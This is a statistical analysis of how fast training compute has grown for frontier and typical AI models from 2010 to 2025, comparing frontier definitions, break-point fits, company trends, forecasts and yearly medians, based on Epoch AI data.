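When Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to record-setting models alone, they found that the record for training compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. From 2016 to 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, it doubled every 7.5 months, so its growth hardly slowed. The later rate is equivalent to 3.0x a year, which is faster than the large-scale group's 2.3x but slower than the rate for regular-scale models.

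For the fit that includes the Go programs, the appendix gives a doubling time of 8.5 months in its table and one year in its text. The table's figure is probably closer to correct, because the table also shows the line rising from 4e21 to 1e24 FLOP over about six years, or doubling about every nine months. But the table has a mistake in the fit without the Go programs, where the upper end of the interval, 7.1 months, is below the median of 7.6. It is still clear enough that leaving out the two programs shortens the doubling time and improves the fit, raising R² from 0.66 to 0.93.

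A second check varied the cut-off for large-scale models, again for 2016 to 2022.

| Cut-off (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Large-scale growth | Regular-scale growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 2.2x a year | 4.0x a year |
| 0.6 | 26 | 2.2x a year | 4.0x a year |
| 0.54 | 32 | 2.0x a year | 3.5x a year |

Large-scale models grow more slowly in every row, so the finding does not depend on the exact cut-off. But all three rows define the frontier by how far a model's training compute is above the average for its time, and changing that distance cannot show whether this is a good definition.

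### The same data under two definitions

Epoch AI ran a better test in its 2024 report, applying the old and new definitions to the same models from 2010 to May 2024. The largest models grew 3.7x a year under the residual rule (90% interval: 3.4x to 4.0x) and 5.3x a year under the top-10 rule (4.9x to 5.7x). Because the data are identical, the difference comes entirely from the choice of rule. Over 14 years, two trends growing at these rates would diverge by a factor of more than 150.

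Training compute for all notable models in the same dataset grew 4.1x a year, which is between the two rates. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the gap between frontier and typical models appears to be shrinking or widening.

The residual rule gives slower growth because its threshold moves with the average. If the log compute of models released around a given date has mean m and standard deviation s, the threshold is m + 0.76s. If the logs follow a bell curve, the models that pass have an average of about m + 1.34s, so

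growth of large models in OOM a year = growth of m + 1.34 × growth of s

If the spread stays the same, the second term is zero and large models grow at the same rate as models in general. They grow faster only if the spread widens. A roughly constant spread fits Epoch AI's results reasonably well, since 3.7x is not far from 4.1x and the intervals overlap. In the 2022 study, large models grew more slowly than the full set, which requires the spread to shrink, as it would if the period began with a few very large training runs and other developers then caught up.

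The top-10 rule has no such link to the average. It also becomes more selective as the database grows, because a fixed number of places covers a smaller and more extreme share of the models. The 2022 dataset has 20 models for 2010 to 2016 and 79 for 2016 to 2022, so a rule that always selects the top 22% would pick about 4 from the first period and 17 from the second.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose average log compute rises at a rate equivalent to 4x a year, the spread stays at one order of magnitude, and the number of models released each year increases from 10 to 100 over a decade. The residual rule gives growth of 4x a year for the largest models. A simple stand-in for the top-N rule defines the frontier as the two largest models released each year. On average, these two are 1.27 orders of magnitude above the mean when 10 models are released, and 2.33 when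 100 are. That adds 1.06 orders of magnitude over the decade and raises the growth rate to 5.1x a year, although the distribution has only shifted upwards and kept its shape.

This extra growth is real if developers are training ten times as many models. The largest models are then further above the average, and the top-10 rule correctly includes that growth. But some of the growth is an artefact if the database just covers recent years more thoroughly. Epoch AI's comparison cannot distinguish between these cases, so 5.3x may be somewhat too high.

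Even so, the residual rule is unsuitable for measuring the gap between the frontier and the typical model. If the logs of training compute follow a bell curve, the largest models always average about 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured gap depends on the spread of the whole database. The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that notable models became less spread out in compute between 2016 and 2022, but much weaker evidence that the frontier was growing slowly.

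## How fast have the top five, the top ten and all notable models grown?

Between 2010 and May 2024, training compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models and 5.3x a year for models that ranked in the top 10 at release. Growth in the top 10 seems to have slowed to about 4x a year from around 2018, although the rate depends on how the slowdown is modelled. The latest published figures are 5x a year for the five largest language models since 2020 and 4.4x a year for all notable models since 2010.

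### The 2024 estimates

For its 2024 report, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. It fitted one log-linear trend to all of them and another to the models in the top 10 at release. It then fitted the top 10 again with a line whose slope could change partway. The two lower rows of the table show the results of that fit.

| Models | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
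|---|---|---|---|
| All notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 5.9 months |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 5.0 months |
| Top 10, without the AlphaGo runs | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 5.8 months |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo runs | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 7.0 months |

The intervals in the first two rows do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Even so, Epoch AI recommends summarising recent growth in both groups as 4x to 5x a year. That range is a reasonable baseline for a rough forecast, but it is too coarse for comparing the groups because it is about as wide as the difference between them.

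### Testing for a break around 2018

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that the growth rate never changed. Epoch AI compared it with three other shapes. A kinked line changes slope at some date but stays connected, and a line with a jump can also move up or down at that date. A hyperbolic curve gets steadily steeper. The first three can be written as:

- straight: log C = α + β × t
- kinked: log C = α + β × t + δ × max(0, t − τ)
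- kinked with a jump: the same, plus γ for every model released after τ

Here τ is the date of the break, δ is the change in slope and γ is the size of the jump.

A more flexible line always fits at least as well, so a closer fit is no evidence of a break by itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by charging for each number that the fit has to estimate:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

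where k is the number of estimated quantities, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the fitted line. The lowest score wins. With 333 models, each extra quantity costs 5.8 points, and a kink needs two, its date and the second slope. As a rough guide, a difference of d points corresponds to odds of exp(d/2) to 1, so 10 points is about 150 to 1.

For all notable models, the straight line has a slightly better BIC than the kinked line, at 1,352 against 1,358. This result is uncertain, because the kinked line does better in 42% of the bootstrap samples. The kinked line's central estimate is that growth sped up to about 5.6x a year after December 2018, but the interval runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The upper end is so high because some samples put the break as late as October 2023, which leaves only a few months of models to determine the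 final slope. Epoch AI concludes that it cannot rule out an acceleration.

For the top 10, both lines with a break beat the straight line in every bootstrap sample.

| Fit to the top 10 | BIC | Growth after the break | Date of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without the AlphaGo runs* | | | |
| Straight | 222.4 | 5.3x throughout | none |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 |
| Kinked with a jump | 203.2 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 |
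| *With the AlphaGo runs* | | | |
| Straight | 239.3 | 5.3x throughout | none |
| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 |
| Kinked with a jump | 195.1 | 4.35x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 |

BIC scores are comparable only within each half of the table, because the two halves use different data. Without the AlphaGo runs, the kinked line scores 21 points better than the straight one, which corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to 1 in its favour. It scores less than 2 points better than the line with a jump, a negligible difference. The data therefore support some kind of break, but don't show whether growth afterwards was 4.2x or 4.8x a year.

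The 3.3x figure needs more caution than it usually gets. It comes from fitting a kinked line to data that includes the two AlphaGo runs. A line with a jump fits the same data better, with a BIC 6 points lower, and gives 4.35x. Using the best-scoring fit for each dataset, recent growth is 4.2x without the AlphaGo runs and 4.35x with them, so including them makes little difference. The 3.3x rate appears only when they are included and the line is not allowed to drop after them.

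The break may also matter little. It looks overwhelming under BIC but makes almost no difference to how well the line predicts models left out of the fit. Epoch AI tested this with tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each line to nine-tenths of the models and measuring its error on the rest. Without the AlphaGo runs, the mean squared error is 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kinked line and 0.54 for the line with a jump. When the same thing happened with Google DeepMind's models, Epoch AI kept the straight line, but for the top 10 it called the evidence of a slowdown strong.

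### Why the date is uncertain

In the preferred fit, the break falls in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the table. If the fit allows a jump, the interval widens to September 2014 to June 2020, or 40% of the whole period.

The history of the largest runs helps explain this. In Epoch AI's later list of notable models, the largest model of 2010 is a language model trained with 5.4e16 FLOP. Exactly six years later, Google's translation system GNMT used 6.6e21 FLOP, a growth rate of 7.0x a year. The record rose by only a third in the next 19 months. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, it grew 4.2x a year. Two straight segments do not closely match a fast climb, a pause and a steadier climb, so the best date for a single kink could fall almost anywhere around the pause.

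That calculation leaves out the jump from the AlphaGo runs because the Epoch AI list now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4e20 FLOP, each less than a hundredth of its earlier estimate. The new values roughly match the compute for learning alone, without the self-play games, but that is only a guess at why the estimates changed. Neither program would stand out much in a new fit, so including or excluding them may no longer matter. The 2018 break would still need to be retested on the revised data.

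Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

### Lohn's near-record models

Lohn had already reported a slowdown in December 2023. Using Epoch AI's data from the previous month, he compared a straight line with a kinked one for the models that met his 10% rule. The kinked line's BIC was better by 32 points, and he counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Based on a related measure, the Akaike information criterion, the chance that the straight line was better was one in fifty million.

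These odds are less decisive than they look because they rest on the assumption that the models are independent draws around one of the two lines. Near-record models are not independent, because each new record changes which later models qualify. Epoch AI's own test also shows the slowdown, under a different definition of the frontier, but it isn't a separate confirmation because both analyses use versions of the same database.

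Lohn also pointed to OpenAI's GPT series. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days after GPT-3. Combining these intervals with Epoch AI's compute estimates gives growth rates.

| Step | Increase in compute | Days between releases | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106-fold | 258 | about 740x |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163-fold | 469 | about 53x |
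| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68-fold | 1,021 | 4.5x |

This is a large slowdown, but it is weak evidence about the frontier as a whole. GPT-1 used 1.8e19 FLOP, several hundred times less than the largest model on the list at the time, so OpenAI could grow faster than the frontier while it caught up. It had reached the frontier by GPT-3, and its compute growth then slowed to about the same rate as everyone else's.

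Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s, and so far he has been right. Growth of 10x a year from GPT-4 would have required about 4.4e27 FLOP by July 2025, nearly nine times the estimate for Grok 4. The record for training compute still grew 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

He wrote that compute for other models might be growing more smoothly, but that testing this would require a dataset representative of all models.

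### Does the size of the top group matter?

Epoch AI repeated the straight-line fit for the top N models, with every N from 5 to 20. The estimated growth rate ranges from 5.15x a year for the top 11 to 5.44x for the top 17, with no consistent trend as N grows.

| Top N at release | Growth a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x (4.85x to 5.76x) |
| 10 | 5.27x (4.83x to 5.67x) |
| 11 | 5.15x (4.75x to 5.59x) |
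| 15 | 5.32x (4.86x to 5.79x) |
| 17 | 5.44x (4.95x to 5.95x) |
| 20 | 5.43x (5.00x to 5.89x) |

Even the highest and lowest rates would produce lines only a factor of 2.2 apart after the full 14 years. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among sixteen separate estimates would be, because every model in the top 5 is also in the top 10 and the top 20. It does show that training compute for the extra models in the larger groups grew at about the same pace as for the largest models.

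Epoch AI later repeated the check with the top 5, 10 and 15 models, in an analysis that breaks compute growth since 2018 into its causes, and found no statistically significant differences. It estimated that compute grew 4.17x a year, with an 80% interval of 3.74x to 4.62x. Moving the starting year between 2017 and 2019 also made little difference.

That result also makes the lower estimate of 4.2x a year after the 2018 break more credible. A line fitted only to models since 2018 doesn't have to connect with an earlier trend, so it resembles the second part of the line with a jump. In the 2024 report, the line with a jump gave 4.8x a year, but the later analysis gives almost exactly the 4.2x of the kinked line. The database changed between the two analyses, so they aren't fully comparable.

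### The largest models at three companies

The frontier trend could combine companies whose compute grew at very different rates, with new entrants replacing older ones that had slowed down. To check this, Epoch AI fitted separate trends for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, using models that had ranked in the top 10 among each company's own releases.

| Company | Period | Growth a year (interval) |
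|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x (2.5x to 10.2x) |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x (3.8x to 6.1x) |
| Meta | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x (4.8x to 10.1x) |

The report gives 90% intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but labels Meta's as 90% in one place and 80% in another. Google DeepMind's record starts first because it includes earlier models from Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind.

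All three rates are compatible with 5x a year, but the intervals are wide. The training compute of OpenAI's top models could have grown 2.5x or 10x a year. Meta's higher rate may partly reflect how the models were selected. A company's first ten models all make its top 10, however small they are, so a company that started with small models shows faster growth.

The growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Counting only OpenAI's flagship GPT models doubles it to 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI prefers the broader set because the GPT fit has just five points and growth in that series slowed sharply over time.

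Google's release of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 raised the question of whether the training compute of the company's models had started growing faster. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that it had. A trend line with a break had a lower (better) Bayesian information criterion than a straight line. But the estimate of recent growth was either 3.5x or 5.2x a year, depending on the shape of the broken line, and neither version predicted the compute of models left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

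More recent estimates suggest slower growth at OpenAI, though how much slower depends on which estimate is used for GPT-4.5. That model came out in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of notable models puts its training compute at 2.1e26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's, which implies growth of 3.2x a year. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 1e25 FLOP puts it at 6.4e25 FLOP, which implies 1.8x a year.

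### The latest figures

Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026 shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that the trend among the top 5 has risen about 10,000-fold. An earlier Epoch AI summary page gives the same growth rate, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

The data behind the 10,000-fold rise appear to be older than the dashboard. At 5x a year, compute takes about 5.7 years to grow that much, so a trend starting in January 2020 would reach it in September 2025. Growth at the same rate until November 2026 would give a rise of about 60,000-fold. The trend probably ends in late 2025, so the 10,000-fold figure would be a poor guide to what happened in 2026.

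Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of training durations also produced a very similar estimate. It fitted a trend to 42 language models that had ranked in the top 5 since 2020 and found that their training compute grew 4.8x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x. The fit has an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.60 for all notable models. The largest language models stay much closer to their trend line because they are similar systems that a few companies build with similar resources.

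Epoch AI's headline figure for all notable models since 2010 is 4.4x a year, the same figure it gave in September 2025. This rate covers every domain, including vision, games and biology, while the 5x rate for frontier models covers only language models since 2020. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects domain and period as well as size, and can't be read as the extra growth at the frontier.

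The 2024 rates of 5.3x and 4.1x are a fairer comparison because they cover the same domains and years, but they are more than two years old.

### Testing the rates as forecasts

A growth rate is more convincing if it predicts models that played no part in estimating it. In the 2024 report, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP, and projected its compute forward at 4x and 5x a year. The projection for a model released t years later is

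C = 3e23 × g^t

where g is the growth factor. GPT-4 came out 2.8 years after GPT-3, and Grok 4 came out 5.1 years after it. The table gives Epoch AI's rounded projections for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra and extends the calculation to three other large models.

| Model | Released | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 3.9e24 | 5.9e24 | 2.5e24 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1e25 | 3e25 | 2e25 |
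| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4e25 | 8e25 | 5e25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2.1e26 | 6.0e26 | 3.5e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3.6e26 | 1.1e27 | 5e26 |

Four of the five estimates fall between the two projections. PaLM, a Google language model, falls below both, at about two-thirds of the compute in the lower projection. Grok 4 is closer to the 4x projection, and growth of 4.2x a year from GPT-3 would match its estimate almost exactly.

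GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were in the data used to estimate the growth rates, so the results for them are not real forecasts. To test how well the method forecasts, Epoch AI re-estimated the rates using only models from before June 2020, which gave 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for the top 10. At those rates, the projection for GPT-4 is between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP, which includes the estimate of its actual compute but is too wide to be much help for planning. The projection for Grok 4 is between 1.2e26 and 5.9e27 FLOP, a fifty-fold range.

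Grok 4 provides a better test of the later rates because it came out more than a year after the study's data ended. Growth of 4x a year from Gemini Ultra, the largest model in that data, would reach 4.5e26 FLOP by July 2025, and growth of 5x a year would reach 6.5e26. Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP falls within that range. This supports the later rates, but one correct forecast over 19 months is not enough to confirm them.

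The forecast also depends on the starting model. GPT-3 was unusually large, and the next model on Epoch AI's list to exceed it was Jurassic-1-Jumbo. AI21 Labs released that model in August 2021 with 3.7e23 FLOP. Projecting from it at 4x or 5x a year gives 3.4e24 to 4.8e24 FLOP for GPT-4, about four to six times too low. These growth rates may describe the long-run pace well, but a forecast based on them can still miss the next record by a wide margin.

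These tests are also too imprecise to distinguish 4x from 5x annual growth with much confidence. The two projections for GPT-4 differ by a factor of about 2, but the estimate of its actual compute could be off by far more. Epoch AI based its figure for Gemini Ultra partly on benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models with known compute. By July 2025, the projections differ by a factor of 3, which makes the test more informative. But if the estimate for Grok 4 is off by a factor of 3 either way, growth since GPT-3 could have been between 3.4x and 5.3x a year.

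The forecasts have become harder to check since then. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 5x a year would have reached 1e27 FLOP in June 2025, and growth of 4x a year would have reached it in April 2026. In September 2026, the largest run with a public estimate was still Grok 4, at half that amount. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Getting there from Grok 4 would take growth of only about 1.4x a year.

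Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall, but some evidence suggests a real change at OpenAI. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI publication Transformer, points out that each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, broke that pattern, which would have required about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining.

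## Is the gap between the frontier and the typical model widening?

The gap widened quickly in the 2010s but shows little sign of having widened since about 2018, and it may have narrowed. Trends fitted to data up to May 2024 and yearly medians up to September 2025 both support this. The gap is still much wider than in 2010.

### The gap by period

The gap's annual growth factor is the frontier's growth factor divided by the typical model's. The table shows this figure for the growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 report. The frontier consists of models that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. The rows that start in 2018 exclude the AlphaGo runs. The typical model is the trend line through all notable models.

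| Period | Frontier | Typical | Yearly change in the gap | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.1x | ×1.3 (1.1 to 1.5) | about 40 times wider |
| 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 3.2x | ×2.2 (1.7 to 2.7) | about 3,000 times wider |
| 2018 to May 2024, if typical growth never changed | 4.2x | 4.1x | ×1.02 (0.85 to 1.24) | 1.2 times wider |
| 2018 to May 2024, if typical growth sped up in December 2018 | 4.2x | 5.6x | ×0.75 | shrinks to about a fifth |
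| 2018 to May 2024, if both trends jumped | 4.8x | 4.6x | ×1.05 | 1.3 times wider, apart from the jumps |

The ranges in brackets combine the 90% intervals for the two rates. If a and b are the growth factors of the frontier and the typical model, and h is half the width of each interval on a natural-log scale, then

ln(yearly change) = ln(a / b) ± √(h_a² + h_b²)

For the whole period this gives 0.257 ± 0.133, so the gap grew by a factor of between 1.13 and 1.48 a year. The formula assumes that the errors in the two rates are independent, which isn't quite true because every top-10 model with a compute estimate is also in the notable group. If the same models push both rates in the same direction, the true range is narrower.

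The gap almost certainly widened over the whole period from 2010 to May 2024, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Compounded over 14 years, the estimates range from about 6-fold to about 260-fold. Even rounding matters, since the unrounded rates of 5.26x and 4.14x give a 31-fold increase instead of 40-fold.

### Fast widening before 2020

The rates for 2010 to June 2020 come from Epoch AI's forecasting test. The frontier rate is 6.9x (interval 5.9x to 8.0x), and the typical rate is 3.2x (interval 2.7x to 3.8x). This is the clearest result in the table because the low end of the frontier interval is well above the high end of the typical one.

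Epoch AI fitted the trend lines for 2010 to 2020 and 2010 to 2024 separately, so they don't have to join up, and small differences in slope become large differences in height after a decade. The 3,000-fold increase in the gap by 2020 and the 40-fold increase by 2024 therefore don't establish that it shrank 75-fold in between.

Adding four more years of models lowers the frontier growth rate from 6.9x to 5.3x and raises the typical rate from 3.2x to 4.1x. The later frontier models must therefore mostly lie below their earlier trend line, extended forward, and the later notable models above theirs. Both changes slow the widening of the gap, and together they could reverse it.

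### Almost no change since 2018, if typical growth was steady

Whether the gap has widened since 2018 depends mainly on how fast the typical model's training compute grew over that period. The frontier rate of 4.2x covers only the trend after the 2018 break, while the typical rate of 4.1x comes from a single straight line fitted to all 14 years. Comparing them therefore assumes that typical growth was the same before and after 2018. On that assumption, the gap barely changed, though the range runs from shrinking to about a third of its size to widening almost fourfold.

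If the typical trend sped up to 5.6x a year in December 2018, the gap has since narrowed by about a quarter each year. At 3.9x, the lower end of the interval for the faster rate, the gap would still have widened by about 8% a year. The fits to all notable models neither establish nor rule out the speed-up.

Epoch AI also tried a hyperbolic curve, which represents gradually accelerating growth. For all notable models, it scores within 3 points of the straight line on the Bayesian information criterion and has a slightly lower error on models left out of the fit (3.24 against 3.27), a further hint that typical growth may have been accelerating. For frontier models, it scores far worse than the other shapes and doesn't beat a straight line in any bootstrap sample, so their growth clearly wasn't gradually accelerating.

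If both trends jumped around 2018, their growth rates afterwards were almost equal, at 4.8x and 4.6x. But the jumps would also have changed the gap, and the interval for the typical rate is again too wide to settle the question, extending as low as 2.4x. Epoch AI concludes that frontier growth "has slowed, and now aligns with overall trends". This matches the central estimates, but the data are also compatible with the gap narrowing substantially.

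### Yearly medians

Medians avoid the problem of choosing a line, and a few very large runs can't pull them up. Epoch AI doesn't publish yearly medians, but they can be calculated from its list of notable models, which gives each model's compute and release date. The list ends on 5 September 2025 and contains 443 models, compared with 428 in the analysis on the same page.

In the table, the median, tenth-largest and largest values cover only models released in that year. The last column divides the compute a new model needed to enter the all-time top 10 by the year's median. That threshold is roughly the tenth-largest compute among all models released by the end of that year.

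| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Tenth-largest | Largest | Largest ÷ median | Top-10 entry level ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8 | 2.9e17 | none | 6.0e17 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2014 | 14 | 1.0e18 | 6.9e16 | 3.0e20 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 2016 | 15 | 3.5e18 | 1.3e17 | 6.6e21 | 1,900 | 9 |
| 2017 | 20 | 5.4e18 | 7.4e18 | 8.4e20 | 160 | 63 |
| 2018 | 24 | 1.7e18 | 1.3e19 | 8.7e21 | 5,000 | 250 |
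| 2019 | 38 | 1.2e20 | 9.0e21 | 1.1e23 | 920 | 75 |
| 2020 | 32 | 1.0e21 | 4.3e21 | 3.1e23 | 310 | 21 |
| 2021 | 62 | 1.2e22 | 8.1e22 | 2.0e24 | 170 | 9 |
| 2022 | 59 | 1.5e22 | 3.7e23 | 2.7e24 | 180 | 39 |
| 2023 | 64 | 7.2e22 | 1.8e24 | 5.0e25 | 690 | 37 |
| 2024 | 54 | 3.2e24 | 1.6e25 | 3.8e25 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025, to 5 September | 22 | 4.1e24 | 4.4e24 | 5.0e26 | 120 | 7 |

The tenth-largest model of a year is a poor marker of the frontier because its position relative to the median depends on how many models are listed. In 2016 the list had only 15 models, so the tenth-largest was below the median. In 2023 it had 64, and the tenth-largest used 25 times the median compute. In 2025 the tenth-largest used only 1.1 times the median, because the list covers eight months and 22 models. The compute needed to rank among the 10 largest models to date is a steadier measure because it never falls,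 but it also means little in 2012 and 2014, when the list had too few earlier models for comparison.

Both ratios rose steeply up to 2018. The largest model used twice the compute of the median model in 2012 and about 5,000 times as much in 2018. Much of the 2018 figure is due to one image classifier, ResNeXt-101. The second-largest model that year used only about 275 times the median. But the compute needed to enter the top 10 was 250 times the median, so the frontier as a whole was far ahead of the median model.

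From 2012 to 2020, the ratio of the largest model's training compute to the median grew about 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the 2.2-fold annual rate from the fitted trends for 2010 to June 2020, and within their range.

### A peak around 2018

The median was 7.0e18 FLOP in 2015 and lower in each of the next three years. It then rose about 70-fold between 2018 and 2019 and roughly tenfold in each of the next two years. This timing matches the kinked fit for all notable models, which puts the acceleration in December 2018. The medians therefore make that fit more believable than its test scores suggest, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from a later version of the same database.

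The 2018 median is low partly because many of the models listed that year were small language models built to set records on small text benchmarks. Several were based on the LSTM, a design that the transformer later largely replaced, and one used 9.8e14 FLOP, less than most of the models listed for 2010. The median is also imprecise because it comes from 24 varied models. A rough 90% range, based on the models a few places either side of the middle, runs from 2.5e17 to 3.5e19 FLOP.

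Estimates of how much the gap has narrowed since then depend on the starting year. In a log-linear fit to yearly data from 2018 to 2025, the ratio of the largest training compute to the median falls by 42% a year, with a 90% interval of 16% to 61%. If the fit starts in 2019, the ratio falls by 33% a year, and the interval runs from a 59% fall to an 8% rise. The second fit is safer to rely on because starting at the 2018 peak exaggerates any decline. It suggests that the gap is more likely to have narrowed than widened, although the interval includes both.

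The other measure gives a similar result if the comparison starts in 2018, but a different one if it starts in 2016. The top-10 entry level was 9 times the median in 2016, 250 times in 2018 and 7 times in 2025, so the gap narrowed greatly after 2018 but was only slightly smaller in 2025 than in 2016.

The largest-to-median ratio also fell between 2016 and 2022, from about 1,900 to 180. This measure doesn't use Sevilla and colleagues' residual rule, so it gives some support to the narrowing they reported over the same years, from 1,300-fold to 30-fold. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because theirs is between two trend lines and this one depends on each year's largest model.

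### The jump in 2024

Median training compute rose 44-fold between 2023 and 2024, from 7.2e22 to 3.2e24 FLOP, while the largest model released in 2024 was slightly smaller than the largest of 2023. The gap between the largest model and the median therefore fell from 690-fold to 12-fold.

The rise in the median from 2023 to 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With the same kind of rough range as for 2018, the 2023 median could be as high as 1.8e23 FLOP and the 2024 median as low as 1.8e24, which would still be a tenfold rise. However, the rise could reflect a change in which models get into the list as well as in how much compute developers use.

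*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) gives nearly the same numbers. It uses yearly medians of training compute, calculated from Epoch AI's notable models, as a baseline for the compute that countries would have to provide to train leading models.

| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Largest ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 6.33e22 | 5.0e25 | 790 |
| 2024 | 48 | 3.03e24 | 3.8e25 | 13 |
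| 2025 | 37 | 4.08e24 | 5.0e26 | 120 |

They don't calculate the gap, so the last column derives it from their figures. Their count can confirm the arithmetic but not the database. For 2025, they include 37 models, compared with 22 in the list that ends in September. The median and maximum are almost the same in both, so the shorter list's small size didn't distort them much.

Clancy and Naugle report that the median grew 48-fold in 2024 and 1.35-fold in 2025, and call their findings "extremely preliminary". Neither figure would be a sensible forecast for the next year. Averaged over the two years, the median grew 8x a year and the largest model 3.2x a year, so the gap between them shrank by a factor of about 6. If the comparison starts in 2024, however, the gap grew tenfold.

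That rebound depends on Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, the only models in the 2025 list above 1e26 FLOP. The next-largest, a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used 5.2e25 FLOP, or 13 times the median, which is close to the 2024 gap. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is also disputed, since Epoch AI's other list gives it less than a third as much compute. The compute needed to enter the top 10 rose only from 2.1e25 to 3.0e25 FLOP and stayed at about 7 times the median.

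### Language models as a group

Training compute grew much faster for language models than for notable models in general. Epoch AI estimates that language models' training compute grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, with an interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. The fit starts with the publication of the transformer paper, partly because the database had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models before then.

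For language models that ranked among the ten largest at release, a straight line through the same seven years gives growth of 10.0x a year, almost the same as for the group as a whole. But a line with a change of slope fits better in 98% of the bootstrap samples, and it shows growth slowing to 5.0x a year after June 2020. The interval for the slower rate is 3.1x to 7.3x, and the interval for the date of the slowdown is April 2019 to December 2021.

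Among language models, compute grew by 10.0x a year at the frontier and 9.5x a year for typical notable models over the full seven years. This implies that the gap widened by about 5% a year, with a range from a 24% fall to a 43% rise. Dividing the frontier's 5.0x rate by 9.5x would wrongly suggest that the gap halves every year, because the 9.5x rate includes the fast growth before 2020 and the 5.0x rate starts when that growth ended.

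There is no good published estimate of how fast training compute has grown across all notable models for the period since 2020. When Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change partway through its data, the best-fitting date for the change was September 2019. The estimated rate after that date was 6.5x a year, but the interval ran from 1.5x to more than 10,000x, and a model with a single constant growth rate scored better. If 6.5x were right, the gap between notable models as a whole and the ten largest would have narrowed by about 22% a year.

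Medians are useful here too. The next table uses every model that Epoch AI lists under language, including those that also handle images or sound.

| Year | Language models | Share of the list | Median (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Largest ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17 | 71% | 6.9e17 | 4.8e20 | 700 |
| 2020 | 21 | 66% | 2.6e20 | 3.1e23 | 1,200 |
| 2023 | 41 | 64% | 2.5e23 | 5.0e25 | 200 |
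| 2024 | 45 | 83% | 4.3e24 | 3.8e25 | 9 |
| 2025, to 5 September | 21 | 95% | 4.1e24 | 5.0e26 | 120 |

Between 2018 and 2020, training compute grew faster for the largest language model than for the median one. Over the next three years, it grew about 960-fold for the median and 160-fold for the largest. The gap among language models therefore seems to have narrowed considerably after 2020. The naive division gave a similar result, but it couldn't have established that the gap narrowed.

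### Catching up with the frontier

Epoch AI interprets the fast growth before 2020 as language models catching up with the rest of the field. The largest language model released in 2018 used 4.8e20 FLOP, about one-eighteenth as much as the largest image model that year. In 2020, GPT-3 was the largest model of any kind. A group that far below the frontier can grow faster than the frontier until it catches up. After that, its largest models are the frontier, so the two grow at the same rate.

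The slower rate has to cover a shorter period because the catching up ended around mid-2020, and a rate that includes it would describe a process that can't continue. Projecting 9.5x a year forward from GPT-3 would have given about 3e27 FLOP by July 2024, more than 50 times the compute of any model on the list at that date.

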